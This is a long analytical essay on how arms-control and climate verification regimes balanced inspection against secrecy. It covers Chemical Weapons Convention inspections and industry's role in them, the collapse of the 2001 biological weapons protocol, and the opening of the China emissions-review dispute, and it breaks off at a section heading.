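Chemical companies were already worried about industrial spying. Rohm and Haas, a Philadelphia manufacturer, spent more than five years tracing a stolen formula for latex paint to an Australian competitor. In a 1992 survey, eight of the 11 American chemical firms that replied reported attempts to steal their secrets. The survey is a poor guide to how common theft was, because only 246 of the 5,000 companies approached had answered, and victims were probably the most likely to reply. It is more useful on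 how secrets were stolen, and found that current or former employees had taken part in 37% of the chemical industry's incidents. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that inspections would add only slightly to the existing risk, because a rival could bribe an employee more easily than it could place a spy on the right inspection team.

### Moscow accepts and Washington retreats

Routine visits to declared plants can't find secret ones, so negotiators wanted challenge inspections. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) describes the two procedures for them in the draft treaty that the United States presented in April 1984. Under Article X, a state would have to open government sites on 48 hours' notice and could not refuse. Under Article XI, inspectors could ask to visit any other site, but the state could turn them down. The American drafters had in mind the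 Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches of private property.

Article X covered the whole Soviet chemical industry because the state owned it, but private American plants could escape inspection. In April 1986 the United States tried to reduce this inequality by extending Article X to any facility that supplied goods or services to a government. Moscow still wanted it to cover every private plant, including those that American companies owned abroad. The Soviet complaint was reasonable, and it resembled the German and Japanese complaint of 1967 that their American competitors would escape nuclear inspection.

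Soviet negotiators also objected at first that the American scheme was too intrusive and would interfere with peaceful industry. They gave way in stages, accepting regular inspections of the destruction of chemical weapons in 1982 and, in February 1987, compulsory inspections of declared facilities and of places where a state had reportedly used such weapons. In 1986 Britain had suggested a compromise that let the host offer alternatives to full access, such as a view from outside or samples taken around the building. In August 1987 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze accepted challenge inspections at short notice with no right of refusal, and the Soviet Union later accepted the American version without the British alternatives. That same August, the United States was reducing its own inspection demands for the INF Treaty.

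Other governments were less willing. According to Bernauer, Argentina, Brazil, India, Yugoslavia and China feared that a rival would request inspections to embarrass them or gather intelligence. By 1991 the American government had doubts too. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco 1991) noted a growing tendency in Washington to favour a limited right of refusal. The United States, Britain, Australia and Japan also proposed that inspectors and the host first agree on the perimeter of the site. This was the most criticised part of the plan, because a host could use its veto over the perimeter to keep inspectors away from the building they had come to see.

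The United States abandoned inspection "anywhere, anytime" mainly to protect military secrets. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, American negotiators often talked about trade secrets, but the need to hide military and intelligence facilities from foreign spies was a much greater problem in the talks. Some conservatives in Bonn had used commercial secrecy in a similar way in the 1960s. The chemical industry's concern was real but would not by itself have led the United States to retreat.

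Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, argues that political change in the Soviet Union did more to make the convention's inspectorate possible than the almost universal wish for a compromise. This is persuasive for the years up to 1987. The talks then took another five years, even with Moscow's support, and negotiators spent much of that time deciding how far a host could limit what the inspectors saw.

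### How the industry came to help write the rules

American chemical companies had once opposed a ban. Some had made poison gas in the First World War, and they lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of it in war. The United States ratified the protocol only in 1975. During the Vietnam War, public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange persuaded the large manufacturers that military work could badly damage their reputations.

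In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American production capacity, began to support the talks. By then its members no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no weapons sales to protect. They also wanted to help shape the inspections rather than have diplomats impose a finished treaty on them. In September 1989 governments and companies met in Canberra, Australia, where industry associations from the United States, Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia promised to work for a worldwide ban. Company experts then met negotiators regularly in Geneva.

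The companies' views on inspection changed as well. In October 1987 the American association opposed extending the planned checks on industry, saying that no routine system could be foolproof. But in June 1991 it and its foreign counterparts proposed broader checks, with inspectors choosing at random from all the plants in the world capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. Until then the draft convention had concentrated on plants that handled a short list of chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. Under the new plan, competitors elsewhere would share the burden, and inspectors would seldom visit any one plant. In return the companies wanted procedures that protected their trade secrets.

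The American government liked this idea at first, then realised that random selection could bring inspectors to sensitive military sites that made or stored the same chemicals. It narrowed the definition of the plants covered, and some developing countries did the same to protect their young industries. The final treaty covers more factories than the earlier draft but fewer than the companies had suggested. On this point the companies were more willing to accept inspectors than their own government was, although American drug makers later opposed similar visits under the biological weapons treaty.

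### Practice inspections

From the late 1980s, governments tested the draft rules on their own territory in national trial inspections. Officials and engineers acted as the international inspectors at a working factory or military base, while the hosts tried to protect their secrets.

In the third American trial, at a Monsanto pesticide plant in Luling, Louisiana, the organisers tested the danger of espionage by asking a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant to spy on it. He looked at the equipment, read the records and learned enough about the process to save a competitor considerable time and money. This is the best direct evidence that the companies' fear was justified. It may be a worst case, because the engineer had two and a half days to spy, did none of an inspector's normal work and was less closely supervised than the rest of the team. However, a real spy working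 for a rival might have arrived with a list of exact questions.

In the second American trial, the company protected its drawings and sensitive documents by keeping them in a locked container at the plant, where inspectors could consult them again on later visits. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential drawings. The nuclear inspectors' rules of 1972 had dealt with sensitive design drawings in much the same way.

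Britain carried out four trials at military sites. Inspectors chose rooms or buildings at random and saw only those. Greco reports that Britain concluded inspectors could check even a nuclear weapons store without learning its secrets. The British government was judging its own method, with its own people as both inspectors and hosts, so the result shows only what is possible between cooperative parties. East Germany proposed a different approach, which the United States also tested. Inspectors began with the least intrusive measures and went further only if these were inconclusive.

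### Declarations and routine visits

The convention divides the chemicals of most concern into three lists, or schedules. The more useful a chemical is for weapons and the less it is used in civilian industry, the stricter the rules. Firms that make, process or consume more than a set amount of a Schedule 2 chemical must report this to their government. For Schedule 3 chemicals, only producers and traders must report. Each government passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague. Plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals must also report, because they could switch to making more dangerous ones.

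The table gives the terms for routine visits, as set out by the Office of Technology Assessment.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it covers** | Weapon agents and their final-stage ingredients | Possible agents and other key ingredients | Old agents and other ingredients | Most other organic chemicals made in bulk |
| **Civilian use** | Little or none | Low to moderate | High | High |
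| **Notice of a visit** | 24 hours | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| **Longest visit** | Set for each site | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Visits to a site per year** | Set for each site | Up to 2 | Up to 2 | Up to 2 |

For most Schedule 2 plants, the inspectorate and the host government also negotiate a facility agreement. It lists the areas inspectors may enter, the records they may read and the points where they may take samples. The parties can therefore negotiate access to a sensitive reactor once, before inspectors arrive. Sweden wanted to drop these agreements because it considered them too expensive, but the chemical companies strongly supported them.

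Inspectors compare a plant's records with its declaration. They can also check whether the amount of product matches the raw material used, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium. An exact check requires the yield, which is one of the figures a company most wants to hide. Suppose a firm will say only that each tonne of product takes between 0.75 and 0.85 tonnes of a listed raw material. If it has used 80 tonnes, it should have made between 94 (80/0.85) and 107 (80/0.75) tonnes of product. A record of 90 tonnes would need an explanation, but a record of 96 tonnes would not. If the true figure is 0.8, though, those 96 tonnes took only 76.8 tonnes of raw material, and the plant could have diverted the other 3.2 tonnes without failing this check.

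Inspectors may also use a gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer, which separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies each one by its fragments. The OPCW can run the instrument with software that compares the results only with the OPCW's library of relevant chemicals and hides all other results from the operator. The software is another kind of information barrier. It lets inspectors find out whether a listed chemical is present without revealing a catalyst or an unpatented pesticide in the same sample.

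### The Confidentiality Annex

France proposed in 1989 that the treaty have a separate annex on secrets. By 1991 the negotiators had a draft, along with a proposal for four classes of information. The public could see the first class, and member states could see the second. The third would stay within the inspectorate, and the fourth could not leave the inspected factory.

The final annex requires the OPCW to ask for no more information than it needs and to show confidential material only to staff whose work requires it. Employees sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. If an inspector commits a serious breach, the director-general can waive the inspector's immunity so that a court can hear the case. A special commission handles disputes over breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW.

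The OPCW's best candidates for inspector had usually worked in chemical plants, and some might hope to return to the industry. No secrecy agreement could fully remove the risk that they would take trade secrets with them. A government can reject an inspector it distrusts, but the rejection takes effect only after 30 days, so that a host can't stop an inspection already under way by rejecting the team.

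The annex does more to prevent leaks than to compensate companies for them. The draft that Greco examined exempted the organisation from liability for what its staff disclosed, and the final text does the same. Only states have rights under the convention, so a company has to rely on its government to take up its case. Theft would also be hard to prove, because the first sign is often a competitor selling a similar product at a lower price. American companies therefore wanted their own government to pay for losses that inspectors caused.

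### A challenge inspection under managed access

A government that suspects a violation sends its request, with the location and the reasons for concern, to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council of 41 member states. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members find, within 12 hours, that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Under the Soviet proposal of 1961, a single bloc could have stopped a visit. The host country receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land.

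If the host objects to the perimeter the requesting government has drawn, it can propose a wider one. The host must bring the inspectors to the site within 36 hours of their landing. The two sides can then argue about the boundary for up to 72 hours more, after which the host's version becomes final if they still disagree. This resembles the four-country plan of 1991, except that the host's perimeter should include the whole area the requesting government asked to see, so the host can't easily leave out the suspected building. Inspectors may wait up to 108 hours, or four and a half days, before they go in, but meanwhile they can watch the exits and check vehicles that leave.

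Once inside, the team works under managed access. The host must allow the greatest access it can, subject to any constitutional limits on searches, but it may protect things that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can remove papers from desks, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. It can insist that inspectors test samples only for listed chemicals and their breakdown products. It can also ask the team to choose a set number of rooms at random and, in exceptional cases, let only one inspector into the most sensitive areas. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

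Random choice works because the host does not know which rooms the inspectors will choose. Suppose a building has 100 rooms and the inspectors may enter 20. If illegal work takes up five rooms, they have a 68% chance of entering at least one of them. If it takes up only one, the chance falls to 20%, the same as for a single room containing an innocent secret. The method therefore hides a small violation as well as it protects a small secret, unless inspectors can use other clues to decide where to go.

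Many of these measures are cheap. The Office of Technology Assessment advises companies to try taping over a label or gauge, turning an object around or moving it to another room before paying for a special cover. But the company has to decide beforehand what is worth hiding. If it doesn't, it will either leave a secret exposed or cover so much that legitimate work looks suspicious.

The inspection may last up to 84 hours. The team drafts its report within 20 days, and the host can ask it to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report goes to the requesting state, the host and the Executive Council. It records how well the host cooperated, so member states can see whether covered items and restricted access left the question of compliance unanswered.

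### The Senate fight of 1997

President Clinton needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the convention. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed it and called several business leaders to testify on 15 April 1997. The transcript, in the committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), opens with his case against it. He said the Chemical Manufacturers Association represented only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 and perhaps 8,000. Large companies had lawyers and offices in Washington, he argued, but small ones did not even know that inspectors might come. He warned that officials from Iran and China could inspect American factories with more power to search than the American police had.

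Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, replied with much smaller numbers. He counted 11 American facilities under Schedule 1, fewer than 35 under Schedule 2 and about 100 under Schedule 3. Up to 1,800 companies would report other organic chemicals, most of them on a short form. Breweries, oil refineries and makers of plastics were exempt. He said that the chemical industry had helped to design the forms and the inspections, and that rejecting the treaty would be a "slap in the face".

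The treaty's limits support Biden's position on the number of visits. A country need not accept more than 20 routine inspections a year at Schedule 3 plants and makers of other organic chemicals combined. If the United States had 1,900 such sites, each would have about a 1% chance of a visit in any year. Helms had a stronger point about company size. A small firm that depends on one process could lose everything in a single visit, and it has nobody whose job is to prepare for one. The Office of Technology Assessment had also thought that small specialist firms faced the greatest danger.

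*Important Questions Remain* (1997), a paper from the Senate Republican Policy Committee (RPC), sets out the arguments about spying. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, told senators that the inspections would be "a godsend" to foreign intelligence agencies. Critics objected in particular that the United States could not stop a challenge inspection on its own. Supporters pointed to the Confidentiality Annex and to managed access. The inspectorate did not exist yet, so the best evidence for either side was still the Monsanto trial and others like it.

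The convention restricts chemical exports to countries that stay out of it, and the two sides also disagreed about how much American trade this put at risk. The manufacturers estimated about $600 million a year. Opponents answered that only $227 million of exports was affected, or 0.38% of the industry's total. The figures differed partly because the opponents counted only exports. The manufacturers' association's upper estimates were $227 million for exports and $426 million for imports.

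The critics warned that if American courts could shield American companies from inspectors on constitutional grounds, Iranian courts could do the same for Iranian companies. This was a fair warning about the treaty, but it also counted against their own demands, because other governments could cite each new protection the critics won for American companies as a precedent.

### What Congress took back

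The Senate approved the convention with 28 conditions on 24 April 1997, by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. In October 1998 Congress passed an implementing law that turned several of the conditions into binding rules and added others.

If a company does not consent to a routine inspection, the American government must obtain an administrative warrant from a judge. It needs a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection without consent. The convention allows for such constitutional limits, but a judge who took several days to decide on a warrant could use up much of the time that the negotiators had tried to save. The industry had also asked for compensation, and the law lets companies claim damages from the government if an inspector steals a trade secret.

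The second limit is more serious. The president may refuse any inspection that could threaten national security. The American draft of 1984 had denied other governments this right at their own military sites, and the convention does not grant it. If a president used the power to stop a challenge inspection, the United States would break the treaty. No president is known to have done so, but other governments can see from the provision that American acceptance of inspection is conditional.

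The third rule forbids inspectors to send samples taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The risk of disclosure is real, because analysis can reveal much more than whether a sample contains a listed chemical, and a sample that leaves the country can be tested again years later with better instruments. But the convention allows the OPCW to send samples to laboratories it has approved in several countries, so that no party has to trust the host's own chemists. Since the American rule allows only laboratories on American soil to test these samples, other states might reasonably doubt a favourable result, as Washington surely would if Russia or Iran did the same.

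Because the law was late, American companies did not submit their declarations until 2000, and inspectors first visited American industrial plants that May, three years after European companies had opened theirs to inspection.

### The inspection record

By the mid-2020s the OPCW had carried out more than 4,000 inspections of industrial sites. It made 241 a year in the late 2010s, before the pandemic interrupted its work. Inspectors found sites that companies had failed to declare and mistakes in declarations, but there is no publicly known case of them finding a declared commercial plant making chemical weapons. They also watched members destroy all their declared chemical weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023.

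No case of an inspector stealing a company's secrets has become public. Losses as frequent and serious as those predicted in 1997 would probably have led to a lawsuit or a government complaint after so many visits. Individual thefts could still have gone unnoticed, especially if a competitor used a stolen process inside its own plant. The record also covers only routine visits, made under agreed limits and with company escorts, so it can't establish how well secrets would be protected during a challenge inspection.

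The OPCW's known security failures and scares have concerned political disputes. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked beside its headquarters. In 2019 internal documents about a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, appeared online, and the OPCW found that two former inspectors had mishandled confidential information. Neither case involved a factory visit, but both matter to companies because the OPCW also keeps their declarations.

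### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

As far as is publicly known, no government has requested a challenge inspection. Governments and the OPCW have held many practice inspections, with teams, covered equipment and mock arguments over the perimeter.

The Office of Technology Assessment foresaw part of the reason for the lack of challenge inspections. It expected routine visits to make them unnecessary at declared plants, since no government would want to waste a challenge there. Supporters of the convention add that the threat of a challenge deters cheating. That may be part of the explanation, but not all of it, because governments have still had serious suspicions. The United States has formally accused Russia, Syria and Iran of violating the convention but has not requested a challenge inspection in any of them.

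Governments may also have avoided requesting challenge inspections because a request implies an accusation, as Bernauer noted in 1990. Bernauer also noted that short-notice visits under the INF Treaty had become almost routine. The difference is partly that a government could use its INF quota without any particular suspicion, whereas a challenge under the chemical convention requires a stated concern about a particular place. Each year without a request has also made a first request seem more dramatic.

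A government might also fear that inspectors would find nothing. The host may have several days to clean up, and managed access lets it keep some rooms closed. A negative report would then help the accused state, and the accuser might have revealed an intelligence source for no gain. This fear is most reasonable when a violation is small or easy to move. It also suggests a drawback to the concessions of 1991 and 1992, since the delays and limits on access that protect an honest host also make requesting an inspection less attractive.

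The risk of retaliation may also discourage countries from requesting challenge inspections. A country that challenges a rival may soon face a request to inspect one of its own weapons laboratories or intelligence sites. The American government's worries about such sites in 1991 make this explanation plausible, but the evidence is indirect because governments rarely give it as a reason.

Governments have also had other ways to respond. After Syria joined the convention in 2013, the OPCW's Executive Council gave inspectors special access there, including to undeclared sites that other members named. In October 2021, 45 countries used a milder procedure under the convention to send Russia written questions about the 2020 poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia replied with questions of its own and admitted nothing. A challenge inspection would have been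 a stronger measure, but the governments would first have had to name a place to inspect.

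## The drug industry and the failed biological weapons protocol, 1995–2026

Governments have a right to demand inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, though they have never used it, but not under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The 1972 convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins except in types and quantities that suit medicine, defence or other peaceful work. A government that suspects another of cheating can only consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

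Many countries saw little military use in biological weapons when they negotiated the convention banning them, according to *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000). The Soviet Union disagreed, and after joining the convention it built an enormous secret weapons program, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

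In January 1995 member states began to negotiate a protocol that would add legally binding checks. Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford quotes their mandate, which required them from the start to protect "sensitive commercial proprietary information and legitimate national security needs".

### Declarations, visits and investigations

By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise draft of 218 pages. NTI, an American security foundation, describes three basic elements. Each government would declare the sites most easily turned to weapons work, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would visit some declared sites without alleging a violation, either at random or to clear up a question that letters and meetings had not settled. A government could also request an investigation of a suspect site or a suspicious outbreak of disease.

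Klotz and colleagues expected that the members' Executive Council would have to vote to approve an investigation before it could start, whereas under the chemical treaty an investigation goes ahead unless a vote stops it.

Most of the trouble with industry was over non-challenge visits. Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment, argued for them in *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson, 1997). He quoted a British paper's argument that a protocol with only challenge inspections would set too high a threshold for asking questions. It would also leave full-time inspectors waiting for a request that might never come. With regular visits, they would learn what normal work looked like in each country.

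Pearson also pointed to Iraq, where UN inspectors were monitoring 86 biological sites and made more than 150 visits in six months. They kept finding sites with equipment that Iraq should have declared. But the Security Council had imposed those inspections after a war, and no other country would accept anything like them.

### What drug makers wanted to hide

The industry's main voice was the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), whose members developed over 90% of the world's new medicines. Gillian Woollett, who worked for PhRMA, listed its worries in *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests* (1998): the loss of confidential business information, undeserved damage to a company's reputation, and expensive new regulation.

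The most valuable secret might be a production strain, a microbe that a company has bred or engineered to make a medicine. According to a 1999 congressional bill cited in Klotz and colleagues' article, losing one strain during an inspection could cost a company billions of dollars. Inspectors might also learn production methods, such as how the company feeds a culture and purifies the product. Research laboratories held unreleased products, and a competitor that learned about one could change its plans years before the product reached the market.

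A living strain is harder to protect than a chemical formula. In *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol*, a US Commerce Department slide deck, Brown (2021) notes that an *E. coli* bacterium weighs about a picogram, a trillionth of a gram, and can divide every 15 minutes. With enough food, one cell could double 40 times in ten hours, producing about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) cells that together weigh roughly a gram. Unlike a chemical sample, which does not grow, an inspector's swab with one live cell on it could give a rival the whole production strain.

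The material accounting that nuclear and chemical inspectors use does not work for biological agents, because a violator could destroy its stock before a visit, keep one vial in a freezer and grow the stock again afterwards.

The drug makers wanted managed access, and the draft rules for it were nearly identical to those in the chemical treaty. They doubted that it would protect them as well as it protected chemical companies, because a drug company might have to hide more than gauges and labels. It might also need to hide the layout of its production line, its freezers and even its total capacity, which reveals how much it expects to sell. Hiding that much could make an innocent plant look suspicious. Klotz and colleagues, a group drawn from PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists, therefore wanted site managers rather than government officials to decide what visitors saw.

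These arguments were reasonable but incomplete. Inspectors could have killed the organisms in samples before testing them, or used test kits that detect only listed organisms. Drug companies also regularly let health regulators into their plants, though those regulators usually answer to the company's own government and courts.

Industry also argued that visits would find nothing. Seachrist, writing for the trade news service BioWorld, reported its view that a weapons maker with advance notice could flush the equipment with bleach. Visits could miss a weapons program in this way and still reveal too much about an honest company, which can't remove its production line before inspectors arrive.

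### Visits to real sites

In January 1991, American and British experts visited four Soviet biological sites, where their hosts kept them out of key areas. They still saw explosive test chambers and far more production capacity than medical work seemed to need. A Soviet defector had told them what to look for, so the visits are better evidence about inspections guided by intelligence than about random checks. Russia obstructed later visits in similar ways, and the exchanges had ended by 1996.

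Russian officials made a return visit to a Pfizer plant in Indiana in February 1994. The State Department handled it badly, and American drug companies became warier of foreign inspectors just before the protocol talks began.

The United States later held its own trial visit at a government-owned site, where managers had orders to give access while protecting business secrets. Brown reports that the visitors gleaned "limited proprietary information". They also grew more suspicious of the areas they could not enter, even though their hosts had offered alternatives. Their suspicion supports the drug makers' fear that managed access could damage an innocent company's reputation.

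The trial concluded that it is "almost impossible" to show that a site has no weapons work, has never had any and never will. That is a very demanding test. A fairer one would be whether visits make cheating at declared sites riskier or force a cheat to build elsewhere.

European governments ran trial visits too. Britain reported on a visit to a pharmaceutical research facility in January 1998, and that August the Nordic countries submitted their *Report of a trial random visit to a biopharmaceutical production facility* (1998). Germany reported on two trial visits in 1999. None of these governments turned against visits afterwards, which suggests they thought the risk to their own companies was manageable.

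The trials were still few for a system that would cover an entire industry. The Stimson Center's *The Pivotal Importance of a Technically Sound BWC Monitoring Protocol* summarises a study that recommended many more before any protocol was concluded. In 2004, three years after the talks collapsed, senior American industry scientists were still planning such trials with CSIS, a Washington research institute. They built on the work of earlier industry experts who had disputed that effective monitoring must expose trade or defence secrets.

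### The American rejection

When the negotiators met in July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states backed the chairman's text as the basis for an agreement. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said the United States would not accept the text, even with changes. The State Department's International Information Programs published his statement as *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001).

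Mahley's first claim was that the protocol would not catch cheats. Chemical weapons ingredients are toxic and corrosive, so a limited number of recognisable plants make them. But almost any sizeable biological site could do weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of such sites. Governments would declare only a few, and inspectors would visit only a few of those, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating.

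Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 50 and receives five random visits a year. Each declared site then has a 10% chance of a visit that year. A country that wanted to cheat could avoid these visits by using one of the 9,950 undeclared sites, which only an investigation could reach. Mahley added that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have given useful, accurate or complete information.

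His second claim was that the protocol would endanger trade secrets and national security. He said the United States had more to lose because its biodefence program was the most extensive of any country at the talks. Governments would expose their defences if they declared all their biodefence work, but if the rules let them keep some of it secret, a cheat could hide weapons work the same way.

### The replies

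In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001), Pearson, Dando and Nicholas Sims of the London School of Economics objected that Mahley had measured the draft against perfect detection, when the alternative was the convention alone, with no compulsory declarations, no visits and no right to investigate a suspect site. They also expected a typical developed country to declare only tens of sites, without revealing any business secrets.

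In 1994 the United States had itself proposed a binding system with short-notice measures at commercial, academic and government sites, and in 1998 it joined 28 other states in calling for visits. Mahley said the American concerns were long-standing, but Pearson and colleagues counted only 16 American papers among the more than 450 governments had submitted to the talks.

They were right that a modest system can be better than none. They were less convincing on undeclared sites, since more accurate declarations do little to reveal a laboratory that a government leaves out. The protocol relied on investigations to deal with such sites, and they conceded that these would be extremely rare.

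European governments were disappointed but restrained. *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that Belgium spoke for the European Union, while Cuba and Iran were the harshest critics. Before the United States announced its decision, Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, who led the Federation of American Scientists' work on biological weapons, had warned in an article for the Arms Control Association that rejecting the protocol would be "a stunning mistake".

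### Industry, biodefence and doubt

The drug industry alone does not explain the American decision. A year earlier PhRMA had supported declarations and challenge investigations, and opposed only the visits that involved no accusation. A government acting only for the drug companies could have demanded a text without those visits, but the Bush administration rejected the whole approach.

Industry helped to weaken the protocol before 2001. Letting companies withhold information reduced what inspectors could find, and critics then used this as an argument against inspection visits. The Cato Institute's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* argues that a violator would declare its weapons laboratories confidential and keep inspectors out.

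Biodefence probably mattered more. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ plant from commercial equipment and planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax. Officials called the work defensive, but other governments might have called it a violation. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001) argued that routine declarations of such work would build confidence, while leaks encouraged other countries to do the same or worse. These projects gave Washington a strong motive to avoid declarations and visits, although no published document shows that they determined its decision.

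Officials objected mainly because they doubted that visits would detect cheating. Edward Lacey, a State Department official, testified that the convention was "inherently difficult to verify" and that only national intelligence could expose cheating (International Information Programs, 2001). Because officials believed that visits would find almost nothing, even a small risk to secrets was enough reason to reject them. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, detection would have required more access than officials could tolerate.

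But biology had been just as hard to inspect in 1994, when Mahley himself spoke in favour of visits. By 2001 the United States had a new administration that distrusted such treaties, and more secret biodefence work to protect. Doubt about detection therefore seems to have been the main reason, with biodefence close behind and trade secrets third.

The protocol might have failed anyway. Some governments wanted to delete the protection for trade secrets and abolish export controls on biological equipment, which the United States would never have accepted. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological Weapons* (2001), published the day before Mahley spoke, describes serious disagreements the United States had with both developing countries and its Western allies.

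### Why chemistry turned out differently

Chemical companies had helped write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Drug companies offered expert advice on the biological weapons protocol, but Woollett did not present them as a main force behind it. They mostly tried to limit a system that others had designed.

Biological weapons are also harder than chemical weapons to distinguish from legitimate products. Inspectors at a chemical plant can look for a listed substance and compare quantities. But a vaccine maker may have good reason to grow the same germ a weapons maker wants, and a small sample can be grown into a large stock in days. Inspectors therefore have to judge the purpose of the work, which usually requires seeing more of it.

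Chemical companies stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Drug companies faced no comparable loss if the biological weapons protocol failed. The ban on biological weapons was already in force and they could go on selling medicines as before, so their safest course was to oppose inspection visits.

### The talks since 2001

In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the convention's review conference was suspended for a year. For the next two decades governments discussed laboratory safety, disease surveillance and national laws, but not verification. A few governments opened facilities voluntarily. *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes two voluntary exercises. In 2015 three countries visited five of one another's facilities,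 and in 2016 Germany received foreign experts and private specialists in Munich. Both exercises included military biodefence research, which the United States had considered too sensitive in 2001, but the hosts had volunteered and could choose what to show.

In 2022 member states set up a working group whose agenda includes verification. Its talks are the first formal discussion of verification in 20 years, according to UNIDIR's *Verifying the BWC* (2023). *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (Revill 2024) describes the December 2023 talks as constructive and points to methods that negotiators lacked in 2001, including public data and microbial forensics, which traces a germ to its source. *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development* (Paxton and Yassif 2025) lists many options for how to collect such evidence and which institutions could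 handle it.

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain what the system would examine. Software could search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of weapons work without anyone entering a plant. It would be less useful for finding an undeclared laboratory that publishes nothing and buys ordinary equipment. If the system needed company records or genetic sequences, drug makers would have to trust whoever ran it with the secrets they had kept from inspectors.

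In 2026 the convention still has no inspectors, and the working group has moved slowly. CBW Events' *A visit from the High Representative and a modest change of pace* (2025) reports that delegates had reached page 15 of a 29-page draft by the end of the fourth day of their December session. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) restates that the group does not replace the 1994 negotiating mandate, so governments could in principle return to a binding protocol.

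## China and the international review of emissions, 2007–2026

At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, China refused outside verification for stated reasons that had little to do with secrets. Drug companies had stressed secrecy in the biological weapons talks, but it is a weak objection to the international review of emissions. A foreign expert who reviews a country's greenhouse-gas figures learns nothing about its warheads and little about how its factories make things. The dispute is therefore a good test of how far negotiators can answer a sovereignty objection when secrecy is only a minor concern.

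Governments use the abbreviation MRV for the measurement, reporting and verification of emissions and of actions to cut them. Most measurement is arithmetic. If a power station burns a million tonnes of coal that is half carbon by weight, it emits 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 44/12, or about 1.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, because 12 grams of carbon become 44 grams of the gas. Statisticians add up these estimates for every sector to produce a national inventory. Reviewers then check whether the inventory follows the agreed methods and fits the country's other statistics. They mostly read spreadsheets and question officials.

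### Two classes of country

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 put developed and developing countries in separate groups. Both had to report their emissions, but the required detail and frequency differed greatly, according to Lin and Buhi's *The Copenhagen Accord and the Silent Incorporation of the Polluter Pays Principle* (2010). Developed countries filed yearly inventories, which teams of foreign experts reviewed. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, they also had binding limits and a committee that could penalise them. In April 2008 the committee's enforcement branch suspended Greece from emissions trading for about seven months because the Greek system for estimating emissions broke the rules.

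Developing countries had no emissions limits, reported rarely and faced no review. Before Copenhagen, China had submitted one inventory, in 2004, covering its emissions in 1994. By 2007 it had probably overtaken the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide, but outsiders had no right to check its figures.

Governments began to renegotiate these terms at Bali in December 2007. Under the text the UNFCCC published, developing countries would take actions, backed by technology, finance and training, "in a measurable, reportable and verifiable manner". An earlier draft had put these three adjectives directly before the actions. India moved them to the end so that they would also cover the money and technology that rich countries had promised. The United States objected in the closing session, then gave way after other delegations criticized it.

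China took the sentence to mean that outsiders could verify only what outsiders had paid for. Foreign experts could check a wind farm built with foreign aid, but not one that China had financed itself. The American government wanted every large economy's actions open to review, whoever paid for them. The wording allows either reading. China's rests on a sensible principle, that a donor can fairly ask what its money bought, but China paid for most of its climate policy itself, so outsiders would have verified very little of it.

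Chinese companies already accepted outside auditors under the Clean Development Mechanism, a Kyoto Protocol scheme through which they sold emission credits to foreign buyers. Accredited auditors visited the plants to confirm that the cuts were real. China was the scheme's largest seller, so it is hard to believe that the government considered foreign auditors in Chinese factories intolerable in themselves.

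### A hundred billion dollars a year

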